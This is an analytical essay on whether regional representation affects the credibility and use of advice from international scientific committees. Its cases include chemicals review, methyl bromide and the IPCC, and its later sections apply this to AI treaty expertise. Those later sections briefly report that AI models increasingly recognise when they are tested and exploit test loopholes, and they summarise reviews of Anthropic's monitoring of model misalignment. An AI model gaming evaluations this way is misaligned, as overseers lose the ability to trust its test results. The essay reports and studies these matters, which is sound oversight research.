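| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Western Europe and Others | 4 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The regions did not vote as blocs. Sixteen of the 21 votes in favour came from Africa, Asia-Pacific and Latin America, and the German chair was among those who abstained. A country's expected losses were a better guide to its member's vote than its region was. Indian representatives expected a ban to cost their manufacturers $62–100 million, and Chinese representatives expected a cost of up to $31 million. Brazil and South Korea also made endosulfan, but together with Israel they expected to lose only $14–31 million, and the Brazilian and South Korean members voted in favour. A regional quota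 would do little about this kind of bias, because it balances regions but not producers and non-producers.

India's member said he should not be seen as an interested party because he represented the environment ministry, not industry. This answered that charge, but it also confirmed the charge that he was speaking for his government.

Templeton (2011), in *Framing Elite Policy Discourse*, tested how closely members' arguments followed their countries' interests by classifying 569 remarks from the Bulletin's reports of four meetings between 2006 and 2009. India's delegates devoted 64% of their remarks to endosulfan, and none of their remarks on any chemical stressed evidence of harm. Three-quarters of the remarks by China's member concerned endosulfan and two other chemicals of which China was a leading producer. By contrast, 45% of remarks by EU members stressed harm and 21% stressed scientific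 uncertainty. EU governments had proposed all but one of the chemicals under review, so their experts' arguments also matched their governments' positions.

Experts from producing countries may also speak more about a chemical because they know more about it. But greater knowledge does not explain the procedural objections. The members from India and China said that postponing consideration of endosulfan had made the review invalid, yet neither objected when the committee postponed its decision on short-chained chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals in which both countries also had an interest.

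Differences in training do not seem to explain the split either. Chemists made up between two-fifths and half of the committee, and Templeton looked for factions based on discipline but found none. All the members she interviewed described some pressure to represent their countries. The Australian member called his government's observer his "minder", although the South African member thought most members operated independently.

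Employment is harder to rule out. A Swedish member said in 2007 that China's member was a professor who often left the room to consult Chinese officials. At the 2008 meeting, colleagues found China's member constructive and India's combative, although both countries had a large stake in endosulfan. A university post may give a member more freedom than a ministry post, but two people are too few to tell. Each member also has only one combination of nationality, employer and training, so the effects of these three factors are hard to separate.

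The opposition had little effect on the advice about endosulfan because the committee was willing to vote. It voted again in 2009, when India's member put on record that he preferred consensus, according to *Endosulfan In Stockholm Convention* by the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian research group. In 2010 the committee recommended a ban, with 24 members in favour, four abstaining and only India's member opposed, the group reports in *India holds on to Endosulfan*. Endosulfan therefore passed one stage a year, the normal pace. The parties approved a ban with exemptions in 2011, and India's delegation accepted it after getting concessions on exemptions and funding, The Hindu reported.

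Members had much more effect when the committee insisted on consensus. In 2007 a working group agreed that short-chained chlorinated paraffins were likely to harm the environment, but the members from Japan and China then withdrew their support. The committee put off its decision in 2007, 2008 and 2009, and in 2010 put it off again until 2012. The science was more difficult in this case, and members from several other countries also wanted to wait, so national interests were probably not the only cause of the delay.

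Consensus also lets one member block the advice, as Groux and colleagues warned. In 2009 India's member was the only one of 29 on the Rotterdam Convention's committee to oppose listing the pesticide endosulfan, and the listing failed, according to Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009). In 2013 India's member of the Stockholm Convention's committee blocked work on another pesticide, dicofol, according to AgroPages' *Stockholm Convention failed to reach consensus on the listing of dicofol* (2013). The choice of voting rule may therefore do more to limit national bias than any rule about who gets a seat.

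### Exemptions for methyl bromide

Members' links to an industry could matter as much as their nationality. For example, the Montreal Protocol's committee on methyl bromide had to judge whether farmers could do without the gas, which kills pests in soil and stored crops but also damages the ozone layer. Developed countries had to stop using it by 2005, but could ask for exemptions for "critical" uses that had no workable alternative. The committee assessed these requests, and the parties decided on them.

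In 2003 the advisory body declined to rule on countries' claims that they had no alternatives to methyl bromide, and the parties could not agree on the exemptions. The parties gave the body new guidance, and it then recommended approving most of the requests. One of its members objected publicly. Kohler's chapter *Balancing Expertise* (2019) describes how that member set up a table outside the meeting room when the parties met in Montreal in March 2004, with vegetables, melons, pistachios and dates that farmers had grown without methyl bromide.

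Industry certainly influenced these talks. Gareau (2010) argues that it dominates the representation of civil society in ozone politics, especially when the science is uncertain. It is less clear that industry dominated the committee. UNEP's *Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee* (2004) groups the 39 members' affiliations under government research, regulators, government aid bodies, universities, non-governmental organisations, international organisations and fumigators. Only the fumigators are plainly commercial. However, members from developed countries had to find their own travel money, usually from the governments, organisations or companies they worked for.

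Twenty-seven of the 39 members lived in developed countries, and the disputed exemptions were for developed countries. This does not show that members favoured requests from their own countries, although it looks like a conflict of interest. Anyone who had helped prepare a request, or had a financial or professional stake in the outcome, had to stay out of the discussion.

The committee more likely changed its position because of the new guidance. Only six members left and five joined in the year to June 2004, so mostly the same people declined to rule in 2003 and recommended approval a few months later.

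The parties nevertheless changed the rules on membership. UNEP's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* sets a goal of about half the members coming from developing countries, with preference for those countries' candidates where expertise is equal. It also includes a request that the committee publish a list of the skills it has and lacks, and favour candidates who have put more than one alternative into practice. These rules treat regional balance and practical knowledge as separate needs. Because the rules on both changed together, comparing the committee's advice before and after would not show which change mattered.

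A better test would compare requests from countries with and without a national on the committee, as Flues and colleagues did for the climate board. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) shows that the committee was still assessing requests two decades later, so there should be plenty of data.

### What members know about their regions

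Documented cases of members using local knowledge to correct a committee's data are much harder to find than cases of members defending a national position. This may be partly because small drafting groups make many corrections that never appear in meeting reports.

The debate on endosulfan comes closest to showing that a member's nationality changed the advice. Sierra Leone's member, Thomas Yormah, pointed out that there was little evidence that endosulfan persisted in hot climates, and doubted that laboratory results matched conditions in the field. France's member replied that the proposal included data from at least one tropical region and that field data confirmed the laboratory results. The chair added that such pollutants evaporate more easily in warm places, so local data might matter for a national assessment but not for the committee's. The draft decision acknowledged that endosulfan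 fell short of the persistence criteria under certain conditions. The objections may have led to that qualification, but they did not change the decision's conclusion.

Yormah later told Templeton that he had at first sided with India and China out of "a deep non-scientific sense of concern for the poor farmers in Africa". Sierra Leone did not make endosulfan, but its farmers used it, and he worried that the alternatives would cost them too much. This was relevant local knowledge, but the committee does not consider social and economic effects until the third stage of its review. During the first stage, a member with that worry could only question the science or the procedure, and Yormah questioned both.

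Local knowledge also has to be in a form that others can check, so a region's expert may know of relevant research and still be unable to get it into the committee's report. India's member complained that the drafting group had ignored studies he had mentioned, and France's member replied that the group could not verify them without the full texts. Yormah said that members from developing countries could not always open the websites the proposal cited.

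Much of the local evidence came from non-members. When the Rotterdam committee considered endosulfan in 2009, nine African countries had reported that cotton farmers fell ill and died after exposure. At the Stockholm committee's 2008 meeting, an observer from an Alaskan environmental group described findings of endosulfan in Arctic air, snow, fish and other animals. In one of the clearest cases of specialist knowledge changing the committee's work, a representative of BSEF, a bromine industry group, persuaded members to limit their review of octaBDE, a flame retardant, to one commercial mixture. He had a strong interest in the outcome, but he also knew the product better than the members did.

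Members from poorer countries may also have contributed little local knowledge because they rarely spoke. Of the 569 remarks that Templeton classified, participants from high-income countries made 257 and those from low-income countries made 53. The low-income group includes Qatar, even though Qatar is a rich country. Sierra Leone accounts for 22 of the 53, so this evidence depends heavily on one outspoken member.

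The committee tried to settle a dispute over short-chained chlorinated paraffins by inviting two outside specialists to its 2009 meeting, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They reached opposite conclusions about whether to act, and the deadlock continued. With only one expert from each group of countries, nobody could tell whether they disagreed because of their nationality or because the evidence was unclear.

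A researcher could find out how often members supply knowledge that others lack by comparing successive drafts of a committee's reports and tracing each change to the person who asked for it. The researcher could then check whether changes about tropical soils or small farms came mostly from members who had worked in those settings, and whether outside reviewers could have suggested the same changes.

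### A committee open to every government

Giving every country a place was not enough to produce good advice for the UN desertification convention from the start. Its Committee on Science and Technology is open to all parties, and governments are supposed to send people competent in the relevant fields. Countries with long experience of farming dry land, many of them in Africa, can take part.

The advice nevertheless disappointed governments, so they kept changing the arrangements. Kohler's *Science Advice and Global Environmental Governance* covers a decade of attempts to improve them. In 2013 the parties added the 25-member Science-Policy Interface.

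This history suggests that full representation does not guarantee useful advice, but does not prove that the problem was a lack of expertise. The open committee has nearly 200 parties and meets alongside the COP, which would make it hard for even the best scientists to draft a report together. The Science-Policy Interface is smaller, chooses its members differently and works between COPs, and any of these differences could explain an improvement in the advice.

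## Whether representation makes governments trust and use the advice

Organisers of scientific assessments often expect a government to accept advice more readily if its own experts helped to write it. *Brazilian Climate Epistemers' Multiple Epistemes*, a paper by Myanna Lahsen, reports that IPCC leaders share this expectation, which partly explains why IPCC reports stress how many countries their authors come from. The expectation depends on ministers trusting their country's scientists, and on those scientists trusting a report they worked on.

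Governments have reasons to be wary of science from abroad. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) report in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments* that many scholars of international relations think governments expect one another to use information to gain an advantage. Having a compatriot among the authors might reassure a minister that a report isn't slanted against their country.

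Having a compatriot among the experts does not guarantee that a government will trust or use their advice, though. The United States supplied many of the IPCC's authors, but its president still ordered the country to leave the panel in 2026. India resisted the ban on endosulfan despite having a member on POPRC.

IPCC leaders make a weaker claim, that governments are unlikely to accept advice if their own scientists had no part in it. If that is right, the IPCC should have trouble getting its advice accepted in much of the world. Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that 42% of authors on several recent IPCC reports came from Europe, and less than a third from Africa, Asia and Latin America combined. Nearly half of all countries supplied no author to the first four assessments, yet most of those countries later joined the Paris Agreement. This shows that a government can act on a problem without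 having helped to assess it, but not that these governments trusted the science, since they may have joined for diplomatic or financial reasons.

### Brazil and the Amazon carbon sink

*A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South* (Lahsen, 2009) examines whether officials trust their own country's scientists. It draws on ten years of research among Brazilian scientists, officials and activists, and follows a dispute over whether undisturbed Amazon forest is a carbon sink, meaning that it absorbs more carbon than it releases.

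Scientists from Brazil, Europe and the United States investigated this in a large research programme that began in the late 1990s. They put instruments on towers above the treetops to measure carbon dioxide moving in and out of the forest. European and Brazilian teams found a large sink, in some places absorbing about six tonnes of carbon per hectare a year. American teams, who worked mostly at one site, thought the forest was roughly in balance. They pointed out that the towers can miss carbon dioxide released on still nights, which makes the sink look bigger than it is. An IPCC report in 2000 adopted the larger figures and left out some of the caveats.

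If the chain of trust works, officials in Brazil had strong reason to accept the sink, because the IPCC and leading Brazilian scientists had endorsed it. Lahsen found 12 articles on the question in the Brazilian press in 2002, eight of which favoured the sink. Carlos Nobre, who directed the federal centre for weather and climate research, argued that Brazil could profit from the sink and valued the forests' services at $1.5–6 billion a year.

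The officials who set Brazil's position in climate negotiations, in the ministries of foreign relations and of science and technology, did not believe the evidence, and one called it "junk science". Some told Lahsen that Brazilian scientists' foreign training, contacts and research money had made them less able to see the national interest. One said that a scientist without a "domestic way of thinking" was "like a parrot", repeating what people in rich countries taught. A foreign doctorate may help an author be heard at the IPCC, but it gave these officials a reason to discount what the scientists said.

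Policy seems to have mattered at least as much as distrust. Deforestation caused about three-quarters of Brazil's greenhouse gas emissions, and the two ministries wanted to keep it out of the negotiations as far as possible. They also opposed letting countries earn carbon credits for protecting standing forest. Evidence that the forest was a carbon sink made cutting it down look even worse. The environment ministry, which wanted the credits, was much more receptive to this evidence. Lahsen concludes that each part of the government accepted or rejected the evidence according to the policy it already favoured.

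The officials also had scientific objections. The one who spoke of junk science complained that there were too few towers and raised the problem of still nights. European scientists later agreed that six tonnes was unrealistically high. By 2006 the Americans put the sink at no more than 0.5 tonnes, and the Europeans and Brazilians put it at 0.5 to 1. The officials were right to doubt the early figures, though they may have rejected them partly because the figures supported a policy they opposed.

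The case is therefore good evidence that officials do not automatically trust their compatriots, but weaker evidence that these officials should have trusted them. It also concerns a research programme and a single finding, while an advisory body gives advice over many years. Brazilian policymakers generally rated their climate scientists highly and wanted them on the IPCC. They may have seen having Brazilians on the panel as protection against bad advice, but not as a reason to accept its advice.

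A government may care more about who chooses the experts than about their nationality. Brazil's environment ministry invited Nobre to join the country's delegation to the climate talks, while the two more powerful ministries avoided scientists who wanted forest credits. This fits Kohler's argument that governments feel more responsible for advice when they have helped choose the advisers. However, the ministry probably invited Nobre because it agreed with him, in which case the invitation resulted from trust rather than creating it.

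### India and the early IPCC

Indian officials paid little attention to international environmental assessments, which was a bigger problem than distrust. *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?*, Frank Biermann's study of Indian policymaking, found that the assessments had a limited effect there. The main reasons it gives are that global environmental problems were low on the national agenda, India had little independent research capacity on them, and few experts from developing countries took part in the assessments. Biermann recommends including more of these experts, but also building up domestic research and paying more attention to developing countries' concerns.

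Only one of the three reasons is about representation, and a study of a single country cannot show how much that reason mattered. If the IPCC had doubled the number of Indian authors and changed nothing else, the government would still have had other priorities and few researchers to explain what the reports meant for India.

Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, describe the obstacles in India more fully. The study used detailed interviews, according to its published version, *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India*. In the 1990s, one person in the environment ministry handled all IPCC matters, along with other issues from the 1992 Rio summit. Some Indian experts never heard that the IPCC wanted authors or reviewers, while others received requests from several working groups at once. The government had no formal way of getting scientific advice on climate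 change, so even a report that Indian scientists had helped write had no obvious route to a minister.

Indian climate research was also short of money. The national climate research programme had about $2.5 million for five years, while the American programme had $1.7 billion a year, most of it for climate. One Indian climate modeller, a lead author for the IPCC, had tried for five years to get a $10,000 computer without success.

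Indian participation in the IPCC rose between the first assessment and the second, mainly in the groups on impacts and policy. Some Indian participants felt that they had at least got their concerns heard, while other researchers thought that contributions from poorer countries did not really shape the reports. Many also saw the process as unequal and worried that a "consensus" document would endorse it. For these researchers, more Indian names on the report could have made the problem worse by making the process look fair.

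Indian scientists had a concrete reason to think that others ignored their work. After the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how much methane came from India's rice fields, Indian scientists took their own measurements and arrived at about four million tonnes a year, far less than the agency's estimate. They published reasons for the difference, including Indian soils and farming practices. According to Kandlikar and Sagar, researchers abroad neither refuted the findings nor accepted them. A government that sees this may conclude that seats on an assessment body are worth little unless the other members read what its scientists write.

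Taking part did have one useful, indirect effect. Indian scientists had joined an international programme on tropical oceans and the atmosphere, and many people in India thought the country had contributed too little to a subject so important to it. This led to the national research programme. Participation may therefore help a government use advice years later, once the country has more people who can interpret it.

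Economic interest seems to have been better at getting attention. The issue of climate change reached India just as the government was opening up the economy, and it aroused little public debate. But trade rules on intellectual property provoked arguments everywhere from Delhi to poor farming villages, because people could see how the rules might let others take over local knowledge.

### The Global Environmental Assessment project

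Both studies of India came out of the Global Environmental Assessment project, so they are not fully independent of each other. The project, a research programme based at Harvard University, studied why some assessments change what governments and others do while most do not. It also produced the credibility, relevance and legitimacy framework.

Clark and colleagues write that the process of making an assessment, in which scientists, officials and others argue and learn from each other, influences people more than the finished report does. The researchers had at first expected influence to depend on the reports' content and on how the organisers made them credible, but they changed their minds halfway through. On this view, an expert's nationality matters less than whether the people who will use the advice have taken part in producing it, so an expert who drafts a chapter but never speaks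 to their own country's ministry adds little.

The project's cases point in different directions on representation:

- Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments that the European Union and the World Bank had commissioned. She explained the differences by how the assessments were carried out, from collecting data to writing the final reports.
- Stacy VanDeveer found that assessments of acid rain gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the region's politics changed, and much less because the assessments did.
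- Noelle Eckley Selin studied assessments of persistent organic pollutants made under a regional air pollution treaty. They focused on Europe and North America, yet had significant influence on the global negotiations over these chemicals.

The last case is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that governments need their own experts among the authors. Governments used science from a fairly narrow group in the global negotiations that led to the Stockholm Convention, but the parties then gave most of the seats on its chemicals committee to other regions. They evidently wanted representation once the treaty had a permanent committee. They may have thought a say in decisions about particular chemicals mattered more than a say in the general case for acting.

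Clark and colleagues say they chose their cases, some of them purely regional, to explore ideas rather than test them. They also define influence broadly, counting an assessment as influential if it changes people's beliefs, goals or ways of framing a problem, even if no government adopts a recommendation. Their findings are therefore better evidence of what can make an assessment influential than of how often representation makes it so.

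### Experiments on where research comes from

Experiments can isolate the effect of an author's country, which case studies cannot, by changing the country while keeping the text the same. Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research*, did this with 347 clinicians in England. Each clinician rated four research abstracts, on tuberculosis, HIV services, a cholesterol drug and methadone treatment, and rated them again four weeks later. Between the two ratings, the researchers switched the authors' affiliations from institutions in rich countries to institutions in poor ones, or the reverse.

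The results below come from Skopec, Issa and colleagues (2020), in *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a review that Harris co-wrote.

| What clinicians rated, from 0 to 100 | Average gain from a high-income source | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to their practice | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Likelihood of recommending it to a colleague | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |
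| Strength of the evidence | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |

Strength of evidence is the closest of the three to credibility, and the country affected it so little that the true effect could be zero. The effect on relevance is clearer but harder to call a bias. A doctor in Leeds could reasonably think that a study of HIV services in a poor country applies less well to their patients. An official in Lagos might think the same about a Swedish study, and would then find a report more relevant if some of its authors worked in West Africa.

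A larger experiment found even less evidence of bias. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract that appeared to come from a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one in another country. Changing the university's prestige or country was unlikely to have an effect of more than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20. Of 36 comparisons within individual fields, two were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and one of those went against the prestigious university.

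Governments may give more weight to an expert's university than to the expert's country. Skopec and colleagues describe an experiment at a computer science conference in which some reviewers could see who had written each paper and others could not. Among reviewers who could see the names, papers from top universities had about 58% higher odds of a favourable review, but papers from the United States had no advantage. If governments judge committee members in the same way, a toxicologist from Lagos with a post at a famous university would lend a committee more credibility than an equally good one without such a post.

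The claim about governments requires that readers think more of work that includes someone like them, but these experiments tested whether readers think less of work from poorer countries. As Nielsen and colleagues point out, people may also ignore work from less prestigious places without reading it. The experiments could not detect that bias because participants had to read the abstract.

*From Participation to Trust?* (Momme, Hendriks and Enzingmüller, 2025) bears more directly on legitimacy. It reports an online experiment with 725 people that varied the level of participation in designing a science article. Active participation made the scientist seem more honest and well-meaning, but there was no sign that it changed how expert the scientist seemed or how credible the article seemed. A more open process may therefore increase trust in fairness without changing trust in competence. However,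 the participants were not officials with a national interest at stake, and designing an article is very different from assessing a chemical.

Writers on AI governance often assume that representation makes governments trust and use expert advice. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for example, argues that a fair and credible international mechanism must include countries at different stages of development. It notes in support that only six of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five main international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. But a government may refuse to sign because it dislikes the text, so the figure is weak evidence on whether representation would make it trust the advice.

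Researchers could test this more directly by showing officials from many countries the same draft advice on AI, with each official randomly assigned one of several lists of committee members. Some lists would have members from only a few countries, some would have members from every region, and some would include someone from the official's own country. The researchers would ask separately whether the process seemed fair, whether the advice seemed sound and whether the official would recommend following it. They could then see whether a change that made the process seem fairer also made the advice seem less sound.

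### Comparing treaties

Another approach is to compare many committees and see whether governments make more use of those with broader membership. Fournier's *Advisors to environmental treaty members* does part of this, using documents to compare the design of more than 40 scientific committees. Treaties differed widely in how diverse the committee members were and how much scientists and policymakers interacted. Earlier research suggests that both features help science influence decisions, but Fournier did not measure whether governments followed the committees' advice.

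Adding a measure of whether governments use the advice would not be enough to show the effect of representation, because committees with broad membership differ from others in many other ways. The desertification convention's open committee disappointed governments, for example, but it has a different job and budget from the IPCC, and rich countries have more at stake in climate change than in the degradation of African drylands.

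Comparing countries within one treaty has a similar problem. Norway has supplied far more IPCC authors than Nigeria. If Norway's government uses the reports more, the authors may have helped, but Norway also has more climate researchers per person and more officials with time to read. A government that already cares about a problem is also more likely to nominate experts, so its interest could explain both why it has more authors and why it uses the advice.

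Governments take turns on POPRC, so a researcher could get round this problem by following each of them over time and checking whether it accepts new controls sooner, or asks for fewer exemptions, when it has a member than when it does not. Flues and colleagues did a similar check on the Clean Development Mechanism's board. But a government might seek a seat because the committee is about to review a chemical that its country's factories make, and having a member could then coincide with more resistance to the advice.

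### Whether legitimacy comes at the price of credibility

The case studies by Lahsen, Biermann, and Kandlikar and Sagar examined real governments but could not separate the effect of representation from the effects of policy, money and research capacity. The experiments isolated the effect of the author's country, but they tested clinicians and scientists who had no national position to defend. Neither kind of study gives much reason to think that an expert's nationality by itself strongly affects whether people accept a finding.

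Clark and colleagues report that steps to improve one of credibility, relevance and legitimacy often undermined another. But the experiments suggest that including experts from poorer countries reduces credibility only slightly. Even when Harris and colleagues changed the source of a whole abstract, its rating for strength of evidence moved by little more than one point in 100. A committee that gave a fifth of its seats to experts from poorer countries would presumably lose even less credibility.

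The evidence that representation makes advice more legitimate is not much stronger. It consists mostly of what officials and scientists say they want, and people can demand a seat for its prestige or to block unwelcome advice. The demand is still worth taking seriously because a government with no experts on a committee can use their absence as an excuse to reject its findings, although Brazil's experience suggests that a government with experts on the committee can find other excuses.

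A list of members shows where each one comes from but seldom shows that a region sent its eighth-best candidate, so if a regional quota does lower a committee's expertise, its credibility may hold up until someone finds a serious mistake in its advice. Governments that disliked the advice would then have a better reason to ignore the committee than its membership had given them.

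## Where AI expertise is found

The cost of a regional quota depends on how strong each region's candidates are, which for an AI treaty will vary with the kind of expertise. Between them, its advisers would need to know:

- how companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the time
- how to test those systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour
- how people use AI in particular countries and languages
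- how to write rules for AI and check that companies and states keep them.

### Building frontier systems

Training a leading model takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, so computing power is a common measure of who can build one. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, as cited in The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). All other countries share the remaining tenth. Companies based in the United States and China also build most frontier models.

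China is closer to the United States in number of models than in computing power. In 2025 the United States produced 59 notable models and China 35, according to Ease My Prep, an Indian exam-preparation site that summarised the panel's report. If these second-hand figures are right, China produced more than a third of the two countries' notable models with about a sixth of their combined computing power. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", which may explain part of the difference.

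China has 69.7% of AI patents and the United States 14.2%, according to Okolo and Raji (2026) in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, which uses data up to 2023. These patents cover every use of AI, so they are a poor guide to who can build a frontier system.

AI researchers are somewhat more spread out geographically than computers. The United States attracts the largest share of the best researchers, but China, the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Canada also have significant shares. China publishes a large share of AI research articles. Okolo and Raji note that most other countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America have few papers at the leading conferences.

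Where AI experts work matters as much as which country they are in. Okolo and Raji cite a forecast that training a leading model will cost $1 billion by 2027, which is more than almost any university can afford. Nearly everyone who has worked on training at that scale is therefore a current or former employee of a handful of companies. A professor in Toronto or Paris may understand the methods just as well, but has not seen what goes wrong in the largest training runs.

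### Testing them

Nobody seems to have counted the people who can test frontier AI systems. The best-known outside group, METR, is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works close to the companies that build them. In early 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all American. An AI treaty would presumably also need people who knew Chinese systems equally well.

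AI experts can be close to AI companies socially as well as geographically. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that the rules on auditors' independence would disqualify accountants with such ties. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it.

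These ties do not show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public. But the most experienced testers a treaty body could choose would often know the people whose work they were judging. If the body excluded every tester with such ties, it could lose most of the relevant experience, as one WHO official feared.

Experience also goes out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the test. Someone who was good at testing the models of 2024 may miss this behaviour.

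### Knowing how people use AI

Knowledge of how people use AI is spread much more widely, though use is very uneven. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

There is much to know about AI even in regions where its use is low. Okolo and Raji point out that systems trained mainly on Western data often fail to account for conditions elsewhere. A tester in Berkeley cannot judge whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Hausa without help from someone who speaks Hausa and knows which medicines a clinic in northern Nigeria is likely to have. People with this kind of knowledge work in hospitals, ministries, universities and start-ups, and many have never published a paper on AI.

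Low internet use makes evidence harder to collect in Africa, where only 37% of people are online, compared with 67% worldwide. Chatbot companies also hold the records of what their users ask, so a developer in San Francisco may be able to learn more about Nigerians' conversations with its chatbot than a researcher in Lagos can.

Still, a regional quota would probably increase this kind of expertise. Okolo and Raji cite a list of emerging AI hubs that includes Lagos, Johannesburg, Bangalore, São Paulo and Jakarta, so each of the larger developing regions should have qualified candidates.

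### Law and verification

People who have worked on rules for AI are also fairly easy to find. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies. Dozens of African experts contributed to the African Union's 2024 strategy, which sorts risks differently from the EU's AI law and has a separate category for risks to African values. But drafting a strategy is easier than drafting a treaty that states can enforce. Okolo and Raji criticise a bill before Nigeria's parliament for lacking technical specifications, which lawyers cannot supply alone.

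Verification, which means checking whether companies and states keep their promises, needs a rarer mix of skills. An inspector might need to find out how many chips a data centre contains and whether anyone is using them to train a model. Almost half the world's data centres are in the United States, and the engineers who know the chips best work for the few companies that design and make them.

General inspection experience is much more common than AI expertise. Many countries have inspectors trained under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Most countries have bank supervisors, though few of those supervisors could interpret the log of an AI training run.

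It may also be too early to verify companies' claims about AI safety. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that these claims are still too imprecise to confirm or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence before they check claims against a standard. If Cotra is right, an AI treaty would at first benefit more from experienced testers than from inspectors.

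### A sample chosen for expertise

A large survey gives some idea of who would fill a panel if its organisers set a standard of expertise but no regional quotas. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts on AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer several times and can change their answers after seeing everyone else's anonymously.

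To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Most had both. The organisers tried to recruit from different regions, and the experts came from 37 countries. The table covers the 211 who gave their region, and its last column scales the numbers to a panel of 40, the size of the UN's.

| Region | Experts | Share | Seats out of 40 |
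|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43.1% | 17.3 |
| Europe | 76 | 36.0% | 14.4 |
| Asia | 17 | 8.1% | 3.2 |
| Oceania | 15 | 7.1% | 2.8 |
| Middle East | 6 | 2.8% | 1.1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1.4% | 0.6 |
| Africa | 2 | 0.9% | 0.4 |
| Other | 1 | 0.5% | 0.2 |

If someone drew 40 of these 211 people at random, there would be a two-in-three chance of getting nobody from Africa.

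Of the 227 experts who named a type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations, 5% for governments and 4% (nine people) for frontier AI companies. Choosing people for their expertise in AI risk therefore brought in little first-hand knowledge of how companies build frontier AI systems.

The experts in the sample met the organisers' standard and agreed to take part, but they are not necessarily the best. Saeri and colleagues invited people from their own database of authors, conference attendees and professional contacts, asked participants to suggest colleagues, and let others put themselves forward. These methods favour people the organisers or their contacts already know. The study's corresponding author works in Australia, which may be why Oceania supplied almost as many experts as the whole of Asia.

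The entry test also favours richer countries, because the qualifying jobs were in AI laboratories, think tanks, government AI agencies, safety organisations and universities, and poor countries have fewer of these. Someone who had spent ten years running an AI advice service for Nigerian farmers might not have passed. The regional gap therefore probably exaggerates the difference in knowledge of how people use AI, but it may be a fair measure of the difference in experience of testing frontier systems.

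The experts judged that users and the wider public were most vulnerable to AI risks, and that developers and governments were most responsible for addressing those risks. Very few of the experts worked for a frontier developer or a government, and hardly any came from the regions where most of the world's people live. Their ratings could still be right, but an African government or an AI company that disliked the ratings could easily object that it was barely represented among the experts.

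### What only the companies know

An AI treaty's committee could be made up of the most talented people in that survey and still lack important facts, because talent doesn't give them access to those facts. A company's employees may be able to use its unreleased models, read its internal test results and watch how its monitoring works, but outsiders can do these things only if the company lets them.

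Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Model 2, the company's most capable model in mid-July. Only Anthropic was using it, and even highly skilled outside scientists could not have run an experiment on it without the company's permission.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that access to a company's internal information can change an expert's judgment. The three reviewers, from METR, examined Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models would act against what people intended. They used the company's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

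The withheld examples changed the reviewers' opinion of one safeguard, but not their overall conclusion. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But if later models are more capable, the conclusion will depend more on the safeguards, and an equally skilled reader of the public version would have overrated the safeguard they had reconsidered.

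The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Publicly, the company called the speed-up significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two, considered this more likely too high than too low, and then called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

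The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, but companies and treaties may use such a number to decide when stricter rules apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public sentence would have had much less reason to suspect this.

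METR could publish its conclusions, but often not the reasons for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. This worry is reasonable for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. An AI treaty's committee would face it too, because a report to nearly 200 governments would not stay secret for long.

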